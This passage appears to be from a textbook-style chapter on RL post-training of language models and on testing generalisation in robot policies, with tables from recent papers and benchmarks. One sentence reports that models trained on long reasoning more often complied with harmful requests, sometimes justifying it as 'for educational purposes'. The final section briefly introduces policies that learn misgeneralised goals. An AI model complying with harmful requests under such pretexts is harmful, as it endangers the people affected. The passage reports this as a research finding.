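The robots that folded laundry in unfamiliar homes depended heavily on what their networks had learned before they practised folding. In language models, researchers can measure more exactly what pretraining and later practice each contribute, because they can calculate the probability that a model gives to any answer before and after each stage of training.

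A language model is a policy that adds one token with each action, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small differences in token probabilities therefore have large effects on the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer, 100 tokens long. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.955 will write the answer 1% of the time. At 0.871 per token, it will do so about once in a million attempts.

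### One in a hundred and one in a million

The simplest way to use a model that is only sometimes right is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For p = 0.01 and N = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the model is right once in a million times, 300 answers will include a correct one only 0.03% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million answers.

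Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it relies on the pretrained model for exploration. GRPO, a policy gradient method widely used for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how its reward compares with the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A training run that samples 100,000 answers will produce about 1,000 correct ones if p = 0.01. If p is one in a million, the run has a 90% chance of producing none.

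Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues confirmed this stall in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). They rewarded four open models for writing an exact 14-word film quotation and gave no reward for near misses. They also trained copies that had first been fine-tuned on examples that included the quotation. The table shows how often each model wrote the quotation before and after reinforcement learning. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

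| Model | Original, before | Original, after | With examples, before | With examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |

One copy of Qwen2-1.5B started with a success rate of 0.31% and hardly improved, while another started at 7.96% and reached 92.5% with the same reward. Size alone didn't help, since the largest model never wrote the quotation and so had no success to learn from. Copies trained to avoid the quotation also stayed at zero.

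However, factors other than the starting probability also matter. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52% and rose sharply after about 40 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and stopped improving at about 10%.

### How next-word prediction produces coverage

Pretraining never rewards a model for solving a problem, so it isn't obvious why it should give correct solutions a useful probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain this by comparing the model with the source of its training text, which they assume contains good answers at a reasonable rate. Their measure is the *coverage profile*,

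Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where π is the distribution of the training data, π̂ is the trained model, x is a prompt and y is an answer drawn from the data. It is the share of the data's answers that are at least N times rarer in the model than in the data, so a smaller value means better coverage.

Suppose the data contain ten equally common solutions to a problem, and the model gives nine of them a probability of about 11% each but the tenth only 0.01%. The tenth solution is then 1,000 times rarer in the model's output than in the data, so Cov_N is 0.1 for any N from 2 to 1,000 and zero for larger N. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* showed that policy gradient training can be exponentially slow even with good coverage.

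Pretraining minimises the average of ln(1/π̂) over the data, called the cross-entropy loss. Apart from a constant, this equals the KL divergence

KL(π‖π̂) = average over the data of ln(π/π̂),

which measures in nats how far the model lies from the data. A few answers can dominate this average. In the example it is about 0.6 nats, but if the model gave the tenth solution no probability at all, it would be infinite, while Cov_N would still be only 0.1.

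A low divergence guarantees good coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL/(ln N − 1), but the divergence over whole answers tends to grow with their length. Chen and colleagues show that even for a class of models with one adjustable parameter, a learner's divergence can be at least H/(4n), where H is the number of tokens in an answer and n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 tokens and 1,000 examples, that is 2.5 nats, which guarantees only that Cov_N is at most 0.53 at N = 300. For 20,000 tokens, the bound on Cov_N is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

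The paper's main theorem shows that coverage improves faster than this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that best fits the training data satisfies, up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≲ (1/ln N) × [ ln M(ε)/n + ε ] + [ ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ) ] / n.

Here M(ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every model the network can represent, to within ε in the log-probability of any answer, and c is a constant. One can choose the ε that makes the bound smallest. The length H doesn't appear explicitly, though M can depend on it. In the class with few parameters, the bound grows only with the logarithm of H. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second term counts only models that differ very widely, so for large N the network's complexity adds little to it.

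The proof uses the same logarithmic loss that kept the errors of behaviour cloning from growing with the length of a task. If a model gives a training answer 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that answer is ln N higher than the true distribution's. A model that did this for many training answers would fit the data badly, so training would not select it. The selected model may still have an enormous loss on answers that did not appear in training, but those answers must be rare in total, so they hardly affect coverage.

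A coin that lands heads once in 1,000 flips on average shows how expected loss differs from coverage. There is a 61% chance that 500 training flips contain no heads, and in that case the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss is infinite because heads is still possible, but it covers the 99.9% of future flips that land tails.

In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the final divergence grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage didn't depend on length. During training, the divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, and coverage predicted best-of-N success better than divergence did for large N. The version of a model with the lowest pretraining loss is therefore not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

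The theorem assumes that the network can represent the data's distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Real pretraining usually makes about one pass through the data with a form of gradient descent. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, plain gradient descent can make coverage depend on length again and normalising the size of each step removes this dependence.

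### RL's Razor

Once a model sometimes succeeds at a new task, reinforcement learning can make it succeed often. Usually many policies would solve the task equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training, which learns from the current model's own answers, tends towards whichever of these policies is closest to the starting model.

The simplest case takes only a few lines to derive. Let π₀ be the starting model, and let p be the total probability it gives to correct answers to some prompt. Sample answers from π₀, discard the wrong ones, and train the model until it reproduces the distribution of those that remain. The probability of each correct answer y rises from π₀(y) to q(y) = π₀(y)/p, so

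KL(q‖π₀) = Σ q(y) ln[ q(y)/π₀(y) ] = ln(1/p).

No other policy that is always right lies nearer to π₀. For any such policy r,

KL(r‖π₀) = KL(r‖q) + ln(1/p),

and KL(r‖q) is never negative.

If the model is right a quarter of the time, keeping only its own correct answers moves it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats from the original model. If supervised fine-tuning instead teaches it to copy a single correct demonstration, which it had given a probability of 0.001, it moves ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Both policies are always right, but the copying one has moved five times as far because it has also given up every other correct answer.

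Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the nearest policy that always succeeds. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition.

### Keeping old skills

The distance matters because training on a new task can damage unrelated skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, on mathematics, chemistry questions, tool use and a simulated robot task. When performance on the new task was equal, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old skills.

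Researchers tested what predicts forgetting by pretraining a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then training it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. The KL divergence between the old and new networks, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in its parameters explained at most 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

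Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels that minimised the divergence. When they trained a network on the answers of one already trained with reinforcement learning, it kept its old skills about as well as that network had. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on which algorithm trains it.

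The derivation minimises KL(new‖old), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(old‖new). This difference hardly matters for the small network, where KL(new‖old) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general knowledge questions, or combining numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and safety. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a much larger model. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

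| Model and new task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
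| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it had little effect except when Llama models were trained on instructions. A simpler policy gradient method learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. The researchers conclude that on-policy data is the main reason for the difference.

Their results only partly support the razor. Across all their models, methods and tasks, divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They also tried supervised training on up to five of the starting model's own correct answers per question. This is close to the nearest policy in the derivation, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it copied the larger model.

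The derivation assumes that training reproduces the whole distribution of correct answers. Two passes over a few fixed samples may instead push the network towards those particular texts. Supporting this, forgetting was mild or absent when Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of each pass. But on-policy data doesn't always protect old skills. In a toy model, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

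### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

These results don't settle which method is better at producing new skills, because a model can keep all its old skills without getting better at anything beyond the task it practised. Chu and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In October 2025, Lin, Sang and colleagues replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT's poor generalisation was mostly due to the training data.

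One test used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After supervised training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles like those in training. When the prompt replaced these commands with numbers, its success rate fell to zero. But when its answers to the new prompt were scored by the old commands, its success rate was 93%. The model had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

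To fix this, the researchers renamed the commands at random in every training example. For harder puzzles, they also replaced bare answers with demonstrations that included written reasoning.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbered commands | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed commands | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 33% | 9% |
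| Reasoning, fixed commands | 100% | 80% | 57% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 36% | 10% |

The experiment is convincing evidence that changing the data can prevent this kind of memorisation. It is weaker evidence that supervised training can replace reinforcement learning, because the reasoning demonstrations came from a model that had itself been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places, reaching only 43% on familiar puzzles with a Llama model. Lin and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the tests themselves, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. Reinforcement learning did better in one of the hardest conditions of an arithmetic card game, where the Llama model had five cards instead of four. It scored 37% with reinforcement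 learning and 23% with supervised training.

Supervised fine-tuning can also look worse than it is when training is too short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at mathematics but had improved little or got worse on other kinds of task. Over eight passes, performance on many of those tasks fell at first, then rose above its starting level.

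Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave a score of 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. The final scores of the 14-billion-parameter model show that the content of the examples mattered too.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
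|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Full reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved performance in coding and science, so the model must have learned something more general than mathematical facts. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned procedures such as checking a result and backtracking from a dead end. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after writing a justification such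 as "for educational purposes". All the models in this comparison had supervised training, so it shows that supervised training can produce broad new skills, but not that it does so as well as reinforcement learning.

A third explanation is that supervised training uses examples that are too hard. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested this in models that process images and text. They sampled eight answers to each training example and called it easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. Supervised training learns from every example, but GRPO learns only from the medium ones, because equal rewards give every answer in a group a score of zero.

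For a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised training on hard photographs raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures of objects. Training on medium examples raised the two by 7.3 and 1.4 points. When the researchers removed only the hard examples from the full training set, average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 57.6% to 61.1%, compared with 59.5% for GRPO. (The paper prints 62.1%, but its four individual scores average 61.1%.)

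These results fit the razor. If the model gets an example wrong eight times out of eight, it probably gives the correct answer a low probability, so learning to copy that answer takes a large change. Hard examples did produce the largest gradients. But these tests covered naming and locating objects, where answers are short. Discarding hard examples could hurt performance more in tasks where the model can learn a new method from a good demonstration.

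In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same mathematics data, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning. They compared the models' internal activity with a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of several models using one shared list of features. Supervised training quickly added many features that the base model hardly used and dropped many of its old ones. Reinforcement learning added few features and mostly adjusted the strength of existing ones.

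The test scores of these models show why keeping skills and gaining them should be measured separately. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a common-sense test before further training, 30.1% after supervised training and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. The 46-point gap between the two methods comes entirely from forgetting. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 20.1% to 50.5%, but part of that gain may come from the model learning how to respond to such questions at all, since guessing on five-option questions would give 20%.

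Shi and colleagues tracked the features across five checkpoints, spaced a fifth of a pass through the training data apart. Ren and colleagues found that supervised models can look worst at about that stage, so the feature measurements may reflect the early damage from supervised training better than its eventual result.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to do something it couldn't do before. According to Clay and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each has only a few attempts at a problem, but that the base models catch up when they have many. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 60%. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the base model has a 95% chance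 of solving the problem at least once in 300 attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning makes existing abilities reliable but doesn't add new ones.

Experiments with random rewards show that at least some gains are of this type. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts and rewarded its answers at random. Its scores on mathematics tests rose, although the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. Their explanation is that the answers a model already gives most often receive most of the rewards and become more probable still. This helps only if those answers are usually right. When the team trained OLMo 3, a model from another family, in the same way, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32%.

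A newer study of models' internal features supports the same view. Shi and colleagues collected questions that a base model got wrong and its version trained with reinforcement learning got right. They found 50 features in one pair of models and 16 in another that were more active in the trained model on such questions across five tests. Switching these features off in the trained models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the base models, without any training, made those models succeed on 13% to 56%. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but didn't use it.

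That conclusion is plausible, but these percentages overstate the evidence for it. On the selected questions, the base model starts at 0% and the trained model at 100%, so any disturbance could only raise the first score and lower the second, which are the expected directions. Only the larger effects are well above the 25% that random guessing among four options would produce.

The main evidence on the other side comes from rewarding partial progress. Clay and colleagues returned to the AIME problem on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had stalled at about 10%. This time, another language model gave each attempt credit for any of five intermediate results. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92%, and some successful solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

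Partial credit can work because the model doesn't have to find the whole solution by luck. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes all five in one attempt out of 100,000 on average. With partial credit, it is rewarded for the first step in about one attempt out of ten. Once training has made that step reliable, the model reaches the second step often enough to learn it the same way, and then the later ones.

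Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result gives no evidence about other problems. The base model had also solved that problem in 5 of 128 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it already had the ability.

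In a harder case, the researchers trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, and it never gave that answer in 128 attempts. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned much of the reasoning, but it still never reached the correct answer. In these experiments, reinforcement learning could teach the model to combine steps it sometimes took into solutions it rarely completed, but could not teach it entirely new steps.

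## How generalisation is tested and what a test can certify

A test on the training problem, like the one Clay and colleagues used, can't show that a policy generalises. What other tests show depends on how many situations they include and how those situations differ from the ones in training.

### Five kinds of test

The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples for the maze robot.

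| What is new | Example | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | The same maze with other starting squares and sensor noise | The policy doesn't depend on one exact sequence of events |
| The environment | Other mazes from the same generator | The policy has learned something those mazes share |
| The kind of environment | Larger mazes, or a tilted camera | The policy copes with that particular change |
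| The combination of skills | Fetching a key and then opening a door, after practising each separately | The policy can join skills it already has |
| The task | Pushing a box onto a target, with no similar practice | The policy can work out what to do |

Random seeds also affect training, through the network's initial weights and the order of its experience. Training several policies with different seeds shows whether a method works reliably or succeeded once by chance. Neither use of seeds shows whether a policy works in another maze. Testing on held-out levels, as in Procgen, shows this, but a policy can pass by relying on something that every level shares, like the position of the coin in CoinRun.

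Success after one shift in conditions is weak evidence of success after others, since a robot that works in dim light may still fail when its camera tilts. The drop in success rate after a shift is often more informative than the success rate itself. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, controls simulated robot arms through a fixed set of tools. On 12 tasks, the system's success rate was 52.3% in standard scenes and 45.6% in randomised ones, a drop of 6.7 percentage points.

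A low score on new combinations of skills can be hard to interpret because combined tasks are longer. A robot that succeeds at each of four skills 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time, even if combining them causes no extra difficulty. A fair test therefore also needs familiar combinations of similar length for comparison.

### RoboCasa365 and the meaning of "unseen"

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) builds such a comparison into a simulated benchmark of 365 kitchen tasks. The training data contain 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks, set in kitchens from a collection of 2,500. The test has 50 tasks: 18 single skills (such as opening a drawer), 16 skill combinations that also appear in the training data, and 16 that don't.

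The table compares the best model in the first results with Auriga and with two entries from the public leaderboard of 3 October 2026, as reprinted in *Axiom-0* (2026).

| System | Single skills | Familiar combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.0% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Paimon-0 | 79.3% | 55.8% | 36.7% |
| Auriga with GPT-6 Astra | 92.2% | 67.5% | 57.5% |

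GR00T N1.5 struggled mainly with combinations of skills, familiar or not. ABot-M0.6 and Paimon-0 were equally good at single skills, but ABot-M0.6 did far worse on unseen combinations. A high score on practised skills therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recombine them.

The first three systems attempted new tasks in the kitchens used for training. Auriga attempted its tasks in new kitchens, but only five times each. Nasiriany and colleagues also tested a version of GR00T N1.5 in ten kitchens kept out of training. It scored 41.9% on single skills, 0.0% on familiar combinations and 0.2% on unseen ones. Its training data also included machine-generated demonstrations, so the new kitchens may not explain the whole drop.

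A test task labelled "unseen" is also no longer new to a system that has been fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of each test task raised GR00T N1.5's score on the "unseen" combinations from 0.2% to 42.1%. A copy without the benchmark's pretraining reached 33.3% after the same fine-tuning, so most of the 42.1% probably comes from practice on the test tasks. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) presents a score of 56.3% on these combinations as a sign of strong compositional generalisation, although its developers had also fine-tuned the model on the 50 test tasks.

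The system in *Harness VLA* (2026) explores each test task in one scene, stores what it learns in a memory, and is then tested on the same task in five other scenes. This is closer to a test on held-out environments than on new tasks. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3% on unseen combinations with its robot model frozen. This is evidence of generalisation to new tasks only if the rest of the system had not practised those combinations either.

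Overlap between training and test data most distorts tests of new combinations and new tasks, because these tests are meant to exclude recall. Suppose 30% of the supposedly new tasks have close copies in the training data, and a robot succeeds at 90% of those and 20% of the others. Its overall success rate is 41%, about twice the 20% it achieves on tasks that are really new. Finding the copies in a large dataset can be very hard, as the dispute over π0.7 and the air fryer showed.

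Repeated testing during development can have a similar effect. Auriga's developers improved their tools over 13 versions while measuring performance on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. They added no task-specific instructions, but they chose changes based on their RoboDojo results. RoboCasa365 is a cleaner test because they ran the finished system on it unchanged.

### MESA and tests that locate the failure

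One way to avoid overlap is to train every model on a small dataset with known contents. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) supplies about 7,000 demonstrations for a simulated single arm and a similar number for a pair of arms, then tests each kind of change separately. The table shows the results for π0.5, the best of the fine-tuned models, and for GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that controlled the two arms through tools without training on the demonstrations.

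| What is new | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layout and surrounding objects | 62.8% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Object positions, or which arm must act | 68.6% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| Individual objects of a familiar kind | 55.4% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| Combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Kinds of object | 26.4% | 18.6% | 52.4% |
| Average | 52.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

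π0.5 appears to do better with new positions than with familiar ones, but the two rows contain different tasks. When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, new positions generally made the models worse. The last column suggests that new kinds of object are hard for π0.5 because they are unfamiliar, and not because the movements are difficult. For GPT-6.1-Sol, which had seen none of the demonstrations, those objects were no newer than the rest.

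Every MESA scene allows several tasks, so a policy can't guess the right one without using the instruction. This makes it possible to measure how often a policy does the wrong task successfully. If S is the rate of completing the requested task and D the rate of completing a different one, the *language following rate* is

L = S / (S + D).

With one arm and new kinds of object, π0.5 had S = 26.4% and L = 44.1%, which implies that D was about 33%. It therefore completed a wrong task more often than the right one, and better motor control alone wouldn't fix those failures.

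Auriga's developers separated decisions from movement in another way. They let GPT-6 Astra move objects directly in the simulation, without the robot's arms. It succeeded in 76.2% of episodes this way, compared with 22.5% when it controlled the arms through a standard interface. Most of the failures with the arms therefore seem to come from execution, though the model also used a higher reasoning setting when it moved objects directly.

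Simulated tests are only partial evidence about real robots. MESA ranks models in broadly the same order as RoboArena, where people compare policies on real robots without knowing which is which, but this agreement is based on only five models. Models trained on real recordings did so badly in MESA's simulator that Wilcox and colleagues couldn't rank them reliably. Tests also stop being informative when they become too easy. On LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark still in use, the best models succeed more than 98% of the time.

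### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in 56 of 100 independent trials. The standard error of the observed success rate is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.050. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.56 ± 0.097, or about 46% to 66%. If many researchers repeated the test and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many trials.

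This formula fails if the robot never fails, because the standard error is then zero. Instead, one can ask which failure rates would make a perfect record unlikely. If the robot fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would make that record unlikely. The upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

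These limits apply only to situations drawn from the same source as the test. If all 300 trials took place in daylight, they put no limit on the failure rate at night. The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 100 trials took place in ten homes, ten in each, and the results of two trials in the same home have a correlation of 0.3. They then give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27 independent trials, and the interval around 56% widens to about 37% to 75%.

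Testing two policies from the same starting situations makes it easier to compare them. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (Ma, Ma and Ma, 2026) compares two versions of a policy on the same 2,500 RoboCasa365 episodes. The new version succeeded in 207 and the old one in 181. In 178 episodes only one version succeeded, the new one in 102 and the old one in 76. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but weak.

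The benchmark's maintainers then tested the new version themselves, and its success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.6%. Chance would typically account for only a few points of this difference. The maintainers didn't publish all their settings, so the cause is unknown, but something about the set-up evidently affected the result far more than the number of trials did. A confidence interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the set-up.

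### PAC-Bayes certificates

A certificate for a policy is a lower bound on its expected return in new environments that holds with a stated probability. If the policy is frozen before testing, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to give this bound. For example, if a policy's average return is 0.80 over 100 independent episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1, then its expected return is at least about 0.68 with 95% confidence.

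PAC-Bayes theory makes it possible to use the same environments for both training and certification. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It needs N independent environments, a *prior* distribution ρ₀ over policies that someone fixes before seeing them, and the distribution ρ that training produces. A policy drawn from ρ has an average cost L̂ in the training environments and an expected cost L in new ones, both between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

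kl(L̂‖L) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N.

Here kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which grows as the two costs move apart. The certificate is the largest L that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose policies from ρ fail in 10% of 1,000 training mazes, training moved the distribution 20 nats from the prior, and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is then about 0.027, which certifies a failure rate of at most about 18% in new mazes from the same generator. If training had moved the distribution 200 nats, the certified limit would be about 38%. As in the Occam bound, the guarantee weakens as describing the learned rule takes more information, but this bound measures that information by distance from the prior instead of description length.

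The certificate guarantees a level of performance but does not show that the policy is optimal. It would be the same whether the best possible policy failed in none of the mazes or in 9% of them.

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, use the theory to certify predictions about a trained policy. They freeze the policy and run it for 100 episodes on a simulated walking or running task. They then use these episodes to train a second network to predict the policy's discounted return from different states. The certificate bounds this network's average squared error on new episodes, with a stated probability of at least 96.5%.

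To tighten the bound, the paper divides the data into as many as six portions and uses the predictor learned from the earlier portions as the prior for the next. For fully trained policies on five simulated robots, the bound with six portions was between about 1.5 and 2.9 times the error measured on another 100 episodes. In the full results, a simpler method that uses half the data for the prior and half for the bound gave a tighter bound for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies, although the paper describes the six-portion version as generally the tightest.

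The bounds were much looser for some policies early in training. For one that controlled Hopper, a one-legged robot, the bound was 2.85 and the measured error was 0.155. The theorem also assumes independent data, but states from the same episode are related. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth state, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

These certificates show that 100 episodes can be enough for a useful bound on how predictable a policy is. They don't show that the policy is good, since a robot that fell over the same way every time could also be very predictable.

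### Predicting generalisation from weights

Testing a policy in hundreds of environments takes a lot of computation, so Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict the result from the policy network's weights alone. They trained many PPO agents, measured each agent's average return in unseen environments, and trained other networks to predict that return. Some of these predictors treated the weights as an image, while others used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight.

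In a MiniGrid task about crossing rooms, predicted returns correlated with true returns at 0.94 for the first kind of predictor and 0.89 for the second. In CoinRun, the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.57, so the better predictor explained about a third of the variation between agents.

The MiniGrid result may also overstate how well the method predicts generalisation. The task has few distinct layouts, so the researchers added random noise to the observations to make the test environments new. The test may therefore have partly measured tolerance of noise in familiar layouts.

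Adding the predicted score to PPO's training objective improved average returns in unseen environments for both tasks. But each task needed its own predictor, trained on agents whose test results the researchers already knew, and the most useful statistics differed between tasks.

A predictor that uses only a policy's weights can't work for every kind of test. Suppose a CoinRun policy always runs to the right-hand end of the level. It might succeed in 90% of levels where the coin is at that end and 10% of levels where the coin is elsewhere. The weights are the same in both cases, so the predictor must give the same answer and be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. To do better, the predictor would also need information about the test environments.

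### Estimating the distance from an unknown optimum

A test can show that a policy earns 9 points on average, but not whether 10 or 100 were possible. Finding the best possible score by listing every state, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, works only for small environments. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) instead compares the learned policy with the best episodes the agent produced during training.

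In a deterministic environment, this gives a firm lower bound on how far the policy is from optimal. If the maze robot once earned 14 points and its learned policy averages 9 from the same start, the policy is at least 5 points below the optimum, because repeating the recorded moves would earn 14 again. In environments with chance, the same moves may not work twice, so Berseth uses the average of the best 5% of episodes, either from all of training or from recent experience.

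The best experience was typically two to three times better than the learned policy. Across five Atari games, DQN and PPO achieved a little over 30% of the performance of their best experience. The two differed little on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. Rewarding PPO and DQN for exploring raised their returns but widened the gap between best experience and learned policy, and larger networks also widened it in the environments tested. Berseth concludes that agents often find good behaviour but fail to learn it.

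Part of the gap may be luck, however, because a policy's best episodes score above its average even if further training could not improve it. If its returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best 5% average about 141. A few rare but very high scores can make the ratio between the best 5% and the overall average much larger.

Berseth therefore also tested small deterministic versions of Space Invaders and Breakout, where repeating the best sequence of moves always gives the same score. The gap remained, so luck in the environment can't be the whole explanation. But in Breakout, the policy came close to the average of its best 5% of episodes once it stopped taking random exploratory actions, so some of the gap there came from exploration rather than from a failure to learn.

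In a deterministic environment, a large gap between a policy's performance and its best past experience proves that the policy is far from optimal, but a small gap doesn't prove that it is close. For example, a robot that has never found the exit can have a small gap because its best experience is also a failure. In two-player games, researchers can look for weaknesses by training an opponent to beat that particular policy.

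## Where capable policies fail

A policy with a good average score can still fail almost every time in situations that its tests rarely include. Sometimes the policy has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The clearest examples come from small video games and mazes. An opponent can also search for positions that the policy handles badly and steer it into them, and the best-studied case of this comes from the board game Go.

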